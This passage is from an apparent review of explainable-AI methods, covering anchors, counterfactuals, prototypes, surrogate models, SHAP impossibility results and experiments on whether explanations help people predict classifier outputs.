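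Anchors are slow to compute for large models because the search runs the classifier many times. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, used the 8-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 3 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The original method took an average of 513 seconds to explain one output. They cut this to 59 seconds by starting the search from rules found for similar reviews, but the average anchor grew from 4.3 words to 5.4 and its coverage fell from 10 to 9 percent. Coverage was measured on altered copies of the review, so it doesn't show how many other real reviews the rule covers. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text picks the shortest rule instead of computing coverage.

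An anchor's coverage also depends on the classifier's complexity. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that anchors could have fairly high coverage for single decision trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, but not for a more complex combination of trees.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have led to a different output. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions because nobody has to understand the model's inner workings to use them. Their method leaves the trained weights alone and searches for an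 altered input $x'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\big(s(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises an altered input whose score misses the target $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the original. The search increases $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

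where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ usually varies. This formula tends to change few features, which makes the answer easier to read. It also prevents some absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, and asked what would give each student an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the answer for one strong student included lowering a grade average of 3.7 to −1.6. With the scaled distance, it changed only the test score, from 48 to 32.4.

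An input usually has many counterfactuals, because different features can make up the same difference in score. Take the invented lender that adds two points for each good account, subtracts three for each late payment and passes applicants who score at least 5. Someone with six good accounts and three late payments scores 3, and would pass with either one more good account or one fewer late payment. Both counterfactuals change a single feature by one, but the applicant can act only on the first, by opening an account, because a late payment can't be undone.

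An applicant who meets all three of the loan's conditions has three equally near counterfactuals, because failing any two of the conditions would lead to rejection. The table compares what a reader can infer from the anchor "steady income and long credit history" and from the counterfactual "with only a steady income, you would have been rejected". The comparison is for a reader who also knows that no smaller number of changes would have altered the output.

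| Conditions met | Actual output | From the anchor | From the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | approved | approved | approved |
| Income, history | approved | approved | approved |
| Income, guarantor | approved | no prediction | approved |
| History, guarantor | approved | no prediction | approved |
| Income only | rejected | no prediction | rejected |
| History only | rejected | no prediction | no prediction |
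| Guarantor only | rejected | no prediction | no prediction |
| None | rejected | no prediction | no prediction |

With all three counterfactuals, the reader could predict every output except the one for an applicant who meets none of the conditions. A reader who had only one counterfactual, and wasn't told it was the nearest, could predict only the outputs for the original and altered cases.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews results showing that finding the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to an input that changes the output, is computationally hard for most single models, not just for ensembles. Decision trees are among the exceptions. In some settings, even approximating the smallest change is hard. Most methods therefore return an altered input that changes the output, without guaranteeing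 that it is the nearest.

Artelt and colleagues also discuss semi-factual explanations, which describe changes that would not alter the output, such as "You would have been approved even without a guarantor." If this statement holds for everyone with the same income and history, it contains the same information as the anchor in the table.

A counterfactual can mislead readers who assume that a larger change in the same direction would also work. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives a made-up example of a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or zero leads to approval, but reducing it to one leads to rejection. Someone who knew only that two loans led to approval would probably expect one to be even better. The paper instead reports the share of possible changes to each feature that would lead to the desired output,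 which is 2/3 for the number of loans, 1 for the guarantor and 0 for age.

#### Changes that people cannot make

Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. For two of the black law students, Wachter and colleagues' method returned a counterfactual with a higher test score and a different race. The students could not change their race, but the result showed that the network's predictions depended on it.

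Other people have no useful counterfactual. In another example from Cheon and colleagues, the most accurate model rejects everyone aged 60 or over, so older applicants cannot change the output by saving more. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches linear classifiers for groups like this one. The paper mentions a model for allocating livers in the United Kingdom that excluded all young patients from transplants, however ill they were. A description of such a group predicts the output for every member, as an anchor with a precision of 1 would.

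Changing one feature can also change others. In a counterfactual, an applicant might be approved with three more years of account history and everything else held constant. But the real applicant would also be three years older by then, so a classifier that uses age may still reject them.

#### Choosing among the answers

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which their search can find by starting from different random points. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that having several is not necessarily a problem, because a method can rank them by relevance. However, *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that different algorithms produced different counterfactuals for the same credit applicant, and warns that a provider could pick whichever best serves its own interests. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation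 Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that there are still no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals, beyond checking that they change the output.

Recent work aims to make counterfactuals more dependable. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for changes that would produce the desired output from several equally accurate models, since a change that works for one may fail for another. Such a change may not exist or may be more than the applicant can manage, and the method could succeed much less often when the models were more diverse. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the classifier itself by using counterfactuals during training. This made the counterfactuals up to 90 percent less implausible and, where some features could not change, reduced the average change needed to reach the desired output by 19 percent.

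### Prototypes and other examples

A prototype model classifies an input by comparing it with stored cases. Suppose the lender stores two past applicants, one who met all three conditions and got a loan and one who met none and didn't. It gives each new applicant the same decision as the stored applicant they share more answers with. Someone who meets two conditions matches the first applicant on two and the second on one, so they get the loan, while someone who meets only one condition doesn't. A reader can predict all eight outputs from these two examples, but only if they know how the lender measures similarity. A reader who thought income mattered most might expect the lender to approve someone who has a steady income but meets neither of the other conditions.

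In most prototype models, a neural network determines the similarity. Hase and Bansal built one with the score

$$s_c(x) = \max_{p \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p\rVert^2}$$

for category $c$. The network $g$ turns an input into a list of numbers, and $P_c$ contains the prototypes for the category, stored as lists of the same length. If a film review has a squared distance of 0.5 from the nearest positive prototype and 1.2 from the nearest negative one, its scores are about 0.61 and 0.30, and the output is "positive". The model had 40 prototypes per category for film reviews and 20 for data about people's incomes. Its explanations showed the most similar prototype and up to six features that contributed to the similarity.

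As with the bird classifiers that Rudin suggested, readers have to guess which prototype the network will place nearest to a new case. They predict best for reviews that closely resemble a prototype in ways the network also uses. The prototypes help little with a review that seems to fall between two categories.

Developers can also use examples to explain a classifier that doesn't use prototypes. One approach is to choose a few typical inputs, so that every other input is close to at least one of them, and show the classifier's output for each. These examples help readers predict the outputs for common inputs but are little help with rare ones, so some methods add unusual inputs that the typical examples represent poorly. Neither set necessarily includes inputs near the threshold, which would teach readers the most about what changes the output.

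Another approach looks for the training examples that most affected an output. The influence of a training example $z$ on the score of an input $x$ is

$$\text{influence}(z,x) = s(x) - s_{-z}(x)$$

where $s_{-z}$ is the score after training the classifier again without $z$. With 20 photographs this takes 20 extra rounds of training. With millions of examples it is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients instead.

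If a classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", the most influential training photographs might show wolves in snow. A reader who notices the snow could predict the output for the next husky, but one who notices only that the wolves are grey would learn the wrong rule. A photograph's influence can also be misleadingly small because other photographs have the same effect. If ten photographs lead the classifier to associate snow with wolves, removing any one of them may barely change the score, even though removing all ten would change it noticeably.

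### Simplified copies

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a linear classifier, that imitates a complicated classifier on all inputs. To make one, a developer runs the classifier on many inputs, records its outputs and trains the simple model to reproduce them. Using the classifier's outputs instead of the true answers matters, because the copy should reproduce the classifier's errors as well. The developer then measures how well the copy does on inputs kept out of its training:

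$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{inputs on which both give the same output}}{\text{all inputs tested}}$$

In the loan example, a tree that checks only for steady income matches the lender's rule on six of the eight combinations. A tree with five checks, at most three of which are used for any one applicant, matches it on all eight. A linear copy that gives one point per condition and approves anyone with at least two points also matches it on all eight.

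High agreement between a simplified copy and the original classifier can be misleading. If a classifier rejects 95 percent of applicants, a copy that rejects everyone agrees with it 95 percent of the time but mispredicts every approval.

A copy can also agree perfectly with the original on familiar data and fail on new kinds of input. Suppose every past applicant had either both a steady income and a long credit history or neither. The lender's rule then approved everyone with a steady income and rejected everyone else, with or without a guarantor. The one-question tree would agree with the rule on every past applicant, including those kept out of training. If recent graduates with steady incomes but short credit histories start to apply, the copy will predict approval for all of them, but the lender will reject those without a guarantor.

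Unlike an anchor, a surrogate gives a prediction for every case, so it is open to Rudin's objection that users can't tell which predictions are wrong. Developers can reduce the risk by inventing unfamiliar inputs and comparing the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's. They don't need the true answers, but they will find errors only if they think of inputs on which the two models disagree.

### Concept-based explanations

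A pixel or a single word may be too small a unit to explain an output in a way people can use. Concept-based explanations use larger ideas, such as snow. A researcher collects photographs with and without snow, runs them through the network and records the values inside one of its layers. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. Its weights give a direction $v$ that points towards "more snow", and the effect of the concept on a photograph's score is

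$$\nabla_h s(x) \cdot v$$

where $h$ stands for the layer's values. If the result is positive for nearly all photographs of wolves, more snow generally pushes the score towards "wolf".

This lets a reader predict whether snow will raise or lower the score, but not whether it will push a particular husky over the threshold. The explanation also leaves out any concept that the researcher didn't think to test. According to Yu and colleagues, the ConLUX method expresses local explanations using concepts instead of raw features. With an anchor made of concepts, a reader could predict the output for any new photograph that satisfied the rule, provided they recognised the concepts in the same photographs as the method did.

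## What can an explanation of one case prove about other cases?

The lender in the earlier loan example approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a steady income, a long credit history and a guarantor. A second, hypothetical lender approves anyone who meets an odd number of them. A classifier could compute this rule, though no sensible lender would want it. Both lenders approve an applicant who meets all three conditions. SHAP averages how much each condition changes the expected output when we reveal the conditions in random order, and it explains both approvals the same way.

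Under the odd-number rule, half of the eight combinations lead to approval, so the average output starts at 1/2. It stays at 1/2 after we reveal one or two conditions, because the remaining ones can still make the total odd or even. Revealing the last condition raises it to 1. Each condition comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, the same as under the two-of-three rule.

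| Conditions met | Number of combinations | Two-of-three lender | Odd-number lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | approved | approved |
| 2 | 3 | approved | rejected |
| 1 | 3 | rejected | approved |
| 0 | 1 | rejected | rejected |

The lenders disagree on six of the other seven combinations, so someone who has the SHAP values but guesses the wrong lender will get those six wrong.

A LIME-style linear fit that weights all eight cases equally does distinguish the lenders, but its result for the odd-number lender is misleading. That lender approves two of the four applicants with a steady income and two of the four without it, so the coefficient for income is zero. The other two coefficients are also zero. A reader would conclude that none of the conditions matters, although changing any one of them reverses the output for every applicant.

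Anchors and nearest counterfactuals do better here. A rule that names two conditions guarantees approval by the two-of-three lender, but for the odd-number lender the rule must name all three. Getting the applicant rejected takes two changes with the first lender and one with the second.

### Why complete attributions can leave people guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They call a method linear if, for any model that adds up one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function.

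They set up the reader's task as a statistical test. The reader picks a feature and a small range around its current value, and wants to know which of two behaviours the model has there. For example, the score might rise with income or fall. The reader sees the attributions and chooses by any method they like, including tossing a coin. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the other behaviour. For any complete and linear method,

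$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that part of the baseline lies outside the small range. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear classifiers don't, and for them the attributions do determine the model's behaviour.

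A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose only income affects a lender's score, the applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is a single person who earns $20,000. Because complete attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, the attribution for income must equal the difference between their two scores. Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the points:

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
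|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| $40,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| $50,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $55,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Attribution for income at $50,000 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

If the threshold is 0.95, all three models approve the applicant. After a $5,000 raise, model B would reject the applicant and model A would not, although their attributions are the same. Model C gives the same output as model A for everyone who earns more than $40,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model in the set has that behaviour and gets that number as its attribution.

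The gradient avoids this problem for small enough changes because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. It is +0.02 per $1,000 of income for models A and C, and −0.02 for model B.

Complete attributions can fail for very simple models too. Bilodeau and colleagues study a family of models that includes the curves $s(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the input $x = 1$, the score is rising whenever $a$ is above 1/2. With a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 3/4, the attribution at that input is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above 4. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign whenever $a$ is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time.

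Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on trained networks, ten for each of five data tables (on subjects from credit approval to the age of abalone) and three image collections. They chose 20 test cases and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables had learned simpler functions.

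The test of direction may understate what SHAP values can convey. It assumes that a large positive SHAP value means increasing the feature would raise the score, which can be wrong even for a linear classifier. The invented lender adds two points for each good account. If applicants have six good accounts on average, someone with four gets a SHAP value of −4, although one more account would still raise their score. A reader who knew the average could divide −4 by −2, the applicant's difference from the average, and recover the correct weight of two points per account. The theorem covers readings like this one, but the experiments do not.

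### What does an explanation rule out?

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question, which also applies to anchors and counterfactuals. Before seeing an explanation, a reader knows the output for one case and perhaps what kind of model produced it. Many models fit that knowledge. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and call the models that also fit the explanation $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $S$ of other cases,

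$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

where $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the collection of all the outputs that models in $\mathcal{F}$ could give on the sample. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a pattern of outputs that was possible before.

In the loan example, 128 yes-or-no rules approve the applicant who meets all three conditions. Only two of them give each condition a SHAP value of 1/6. The values can be equal only if the output depends solely on the number of conditions met, and they can add up to 1/2 only if the rule approves exactly four of the eight combinations. The other three approvals must therefore go either to everyone who meets exactly two conditions or to everyone who meets exactly one. These are the two lenders' rules. The SHAP values are very informative, since they rule out 126 of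 the 128 candidates. Yet the reader can be sure of only one more output, the rejection of someone who meets no conditions. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and do not claim that it makes an explanation useful.

With continuous features, many explanations fail even this requirement:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
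|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | a function whose slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | a tree of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
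| Nearest counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The gradient fails because a function can have tiny ripples. The score $s(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, so for practical purposes it is a straight line with a slope of 1. But its gradient varies between −9 and 11, so an explanation that uses the gradient at one point could give any value in that range.

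SHAP values depend on a larger part of the model, but apart from the average output, they depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with the explained case. With three yes-or-no conditions, almost every applicant shares one. If every feature is continuous, practically none do, and a deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants on a separate branch. The tree can then give those applicants any pattern of outputs and still produce the same SHAP values. Günther and colleagues show that this remains true for any finite number of explanations.

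A counterfactual shows the model's output at one other point, and a very irregular model could give any output at the points around it. If the counterfactual is the nearest point with a different output, every point closer to the original case must have the original output, so the reader learns the output for a region. However, most search methods can't guarantee that they find the nearest one.

These negative results use a strict standard, because they count only what an explanation excludes with certainty. By that standard, an anchor with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative about deep trees, since any given case could be an exception. Yet someone who predicts the same output for random cases covered by the anchor will be right 95 percent of the time. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future work. SHAP values and gradients come without any such figure, so a reader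 who uses them to predict other outputs doesn't know how often those predictions will be right.

### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study how retraining affects rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. A ranking is faithful if it matches how much the model relies on each feature, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order (a different sense from the completeness of SHAP values). They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if two features are so correlated that retraining can change which one the model relies on more.

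If a lender sends a reminder letter after every late payment, a classifier that penalises only late payments can be as accurate as one that penalises only letters. A faithful ranking of the two features by importance puts late payments first for one classifier and letters first for the other. A ranking that is the same for both classifiers and has no ties must therefore be wrong about one of them.

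Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. How unstable the rankings are depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, the feature a model happens to use first keeps an advantage. Their simplified theory implies that if two features have a correlation of 0.9, the model will use the favoured one 5.3 times as often as the other. In their simulations, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single question and 1.3 for trees with three levels. Random forests train each tree separately, so they use correlated features about equally.

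Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 retrained models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1 percent. Features that are interchangeable in the data are then tied. The average accurately summarizes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may be wrong about the model in use. Someone who sees that late payments and letters are tied, and so splits the penalty equally between them, will predict the wrong scores for either version once the lender stops sending letters. To predict the outputs of one fixed model, a reader needs a faithful ranking, but it doesn't have to be stable, and the theorem allows such a ranking.

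### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives an argument from information theory that covers every explanation that works as a complete substitute for the model. It measures the complexity $K(f)$ of a model $f$ by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. If an explanation $g$ is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant $c$, it must be wrong about at least one input:

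$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x$$

The proof is that if $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so the shortest program for $f$ could not be longer than the program for $g$.

The theorem makes Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes more precise, but it is weaker than it may sound. A single error satisfies it, and that error could be on an input that never occurs. A short program may also compute the same thing as a large model. For example, a neural network with a million weights might compute the two-of-three rule, which takes one line of code. The theorem doesn't apply to anchors, which leave some cases unpredicted.

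Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate within a limited region. For models whose scores change gradually, one method Rao analyses covers all inputs by dividing them into a grid and recording one score per cell. With ten steps per feature, this takes 1,000 cells for three features and $10^{20}$ for twenty.

### Are real classifiers like the worst cases?

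The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues and of Günther and colleagues show that misleading models exist, but not that training usually produces them. There is some evidence that it doesn't. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews research which found that neural networks favour simple functions and learn something close to a linear model before adding complexity. The odd-number rule, known in computer science as parity, is a standard example of a function that is hard to learn by the usual training methods when it involves many features. Networks can learn it under favourable conditions, such as when some inputs are much more common than others. Still, a network trained on repayment records seems far more likely to learn something close to the two-of-three rule than something close to parity.

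Research on language models has found similar results. *ProxySPEX* (2025) hides parts of a text and measures how the output changes. A few interactions, each among only a few parts, can often reproduce these changes well, and a strong interaction among many parts usually comes with strong ones among some of the same parts. The odd-number rule has the opposite pattern, because all three conditions interact but knowing one or two of them doesn't change the expected output. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) derives conditions under which a few interactions among small numbers of parts are enough, and checks interaction strengths in 20 random prompts for each combination of model and dataset. These findings are about altered versions of a single text, so they don't show that an explanation of one text will hold for another.

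But interactions matter in practice. *SPEX* (2025) found that a method that looks for interactions identified influential parts of long texts better than methods that give each part a single score.

Other evidence is less reassuring, since the networks on which SHAP did little better than guessing were ordinary trained networks. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) includes a plot of a random forest's decision boundary, with a counterfactual in which an increase in working hours changes the output but a slightly larger increase would change it back. An applicant given this explanation cannot tell whether the boundary is smooth or ragged, because the counterfactual looks the same in both cases.

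### Explanations with guarantees

One way around the theorems is to state how far an explanation applies. Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of an explanation attach a card with this information. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant with no savings, and the counterfactual is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. The card also includes a prediction that similar applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings will be rejected for the same reason.

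The card lets a reader predict the output for whole groups of applicants and shows which changes would make the prediction unreliable. Few people would guess, for example, that opening a checking account could get their loan application rejected. A provider can read the regions that define these groups directly off a decision tree. A more irregular model may have tiny regions, but the card would at least show that.

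The same paper gives an example of misleading SHAP values from a model of heart disease risk. Among the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, the SHAP values for age were higher for older patients. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if they were older. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of other features can also depend on age, and a plot for age alone leaves those changes out. For example, chest pain during exercise might raise the predicted risk only for patients of a certain age.

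The card for SHAP values therefore adds two lines to the plot. To draw them, the provider varies the age of each similar patient and records the largest and smallest change in the prediction. The doctor can use the plot to predict the effect of age for patients like this one only if the lines are close together, and in this example they were far apart.

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) find such a region without looking inside the model. They start with a box around the explained case, run the model on random cases inside it, and compare the model's scores with those the explanation implies. If every score is close enough, they try a larger box, and otherwise they try a smaller one. After ten rounds, they report the largest box that passed. In their main experiments, a score was close enough if it was within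 0.25 of the implied score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Inside the box, a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's output. For example, the threshold might be 0.5 and the explanation's score might be guaranteed to be within 0.25 of the model's. If the explanation implies a score above 0.75, the model's score must be above 0.5, so the reader knows the output. If the explanation implies 0.6, the model's score could be as low as 0.35, so the reader can't be sure of the output.

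The guarantee is only probable, because random checks can miss exceptions. If the explanation fails for one case in a thousand inside the box, 1,000 uniformly random checks will miss every failure about 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 checks, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on credit, medical and image data. LIME's boxes were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP usually matched the model exactly at the explained case but became inaccurate sooner as cases got further from it, while LIME was sometimes too inaccurate even at the explained case. On credit data from FICO, explanations of cases inside a box shared an average of 85 percent of their five most important features with the original explanation, compared with 77 percent for random cases outside the box. The difference is modest, and similar lists of important features don't guarantee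 similar outputs.

### Asking the model directly

A reader who has narrowed the loan example down to two lenders can determine every other output by asking what happens to an applicant who meets exactly two conditions. Even without an explanation, seven questions would reveal the entire rule. With 20 yes-or-no features, it would take about a million questions, which is tedious but possible for someone who can run the model automatically.

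Continuous features have too many values to try them all, but sampling is reliable if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. With such a limit, a score that changes noticeably at one point in a range must also differ noticeably from its starting value over a stretch around that point, and random checks will eventually land there. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to design a test with guaranteed reliability. Suppose ten pixels form a watermark on an X-ray, and we want to know whether changing them by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. If the model's score changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. Without a limit on the rate of change, the score could change between any two checks and the test could miss it.

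Direct testing works best for narrow questions, since the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question before choosing a method, because a direct test of that question can be more reliable than a general-purpose attribution.

Someone who can run the model on the case they care about doesn't need to predict its output. Repeated runs are more useful for finding a rule that people without access to the model can apply later. A developer could test a proposed anchor on thousands of applicants and publish it if it holds. Rejected applicants usually can't run the model, so they depend on the lender to do this testing and report the results honestly.

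## Do explanations help people predict outputs in experiments?

The theorems concern what a perfect reasoner could infer from explanations. Real people may infer less, because they forget and misread things, or more, because they also draw on examples and their own knowledge. The table shows how well people predicted outputs without explanations in experiments where they chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

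| What the classifier sorts | Outputs predicted without explanations |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, fake or genuine (linear classifier) | 53% |
| Hotel reviews, fake or genuine (neural network) | 57% |
| Photographs with or without a bus or train | 57% |
| Two species of fox | 60% |
| Wolves and huskies | 62% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 63% |
| People earning more or less than $50,000 | 71% |
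| Leaves from two plant families | 75% |

The figures for film reviews and incomes come from Hase and Bansal, and those for hotel reviews from *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Colin and colleagues tested participants on the foxes, wolves and leaves in three rounds, and the table shows the averages. The bus and train figure comes from *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), in which participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the output.

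People can learn a good deal from examples alone. After seeing the classifier's outputs for five leaves, Colin and colleagues' participants correctly predicted its outputs for 70 percent of new leaves, and after fifteen they reached 79 percent. With the foxes, they did no better after fifteen examples than after five.

### Can people guess how a network labels nonsense images?

Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people have a surprisingly good sense of how neural networks go wrong. They used 48 patterns that other researchers had generated to fool AlexNet, an image classifier. The patterns look abstract, but the network confidently labels them as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone showed each pattern to 200 people with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from another pattern, and asked them to think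 like a machine. The participants picked the network's label 74 percent of the time. In a later experiment, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88 percent of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels, someone who guesses at random will match the network on one pattern on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone who matched it on two or more as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this measure, about 45 percent of people guessing at random would agree with the network. The real participants matched it on about 10 percent of the patterns, compared with 2 percent for guessing, and none of them matched it on a majority. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns that resemble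 the object, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence.

Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels. The network labels one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. Few people would prefer "computer keyboard" to "volcano", but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" fit the curve just as well. When the alternatives were chosen to fit this well, people picked the network's label out of four 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they picked it 49.8 percent of the time. On a new set of patterns that looked like television static, people did no better than chance.

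The two papers differ more over what counts as agreement between people and networks than over the data. People can often rule out labels unrelated to a picture, but they can't tell which of several plausible labels a network will choose. A score of 74 percent therefore depends heavily on a shortlist of labels that nobody would have when using a real classifier. Zhou and Firestone's participants also did about as well when asked only what the pictures showed, which suggests that they were reporting what they saw and not working out how a network behaves. Some of the overlap between people and networks may still be real. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that slight alterations meant to fool networks can also sway people.

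### Five methods, tested on film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal ran the first experiment designed to isolate how much explanations add to such unaided guesses. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests. Each test used one explanation method and one kind of data. One neural network labelled short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another labelled people as earning more or less than $50,000.

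The students saw LIME's weights, anchors, prototypes, a "decision boundary" explanation that edited an input step by step until the output changed, or a composite of all four. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted the outputs for new cases without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has since used the same before-and-after design to test language models' self-explanations.

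The table shows how many percentage points each method added. It groups the same answers once by kind of data and once by kind of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
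| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and even these are uncertain. Each combination of method and data is based on about four tests, so the margins of error are wide. LIME's true benefit on incomes could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The table also contains 20 comparisons, and if explanations had no effect at all, about one of them would look significant by chance. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

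Because of the same wide margins, the experiment doesn't prove that explanations are useless for text. The results are consistent with LIME raising people's accuracy on film reviews by 10 points or lowering it by almost as much. A gain of more than about 15 points on reviews is unlikely for any of the five methods.

Hase and Bansal's examples of edited reviews show how an explanation can succeed or fail. One review said that a film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the network classified it as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given those two words large positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. Five of the six answers from students with LIME or prototype explanations were right, up from three of six before they saw the explanations.

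Another review praised "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the output became negative. LIME had given tiny weights to all the words it listed, which suggested that no small edit would change the output. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the edit. Only 7 of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on the students' earlier predictions.

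Two features of the design may have hidden some benefit of the explanations. In the forward test, students couldn't look back at the explained examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The edited reviews were also often unlike anything a critic would write, and people may find it harder to predict how a network will treat "devoid events" than ordinary prose.

### Heatmaps for wolves, leaves and foxes

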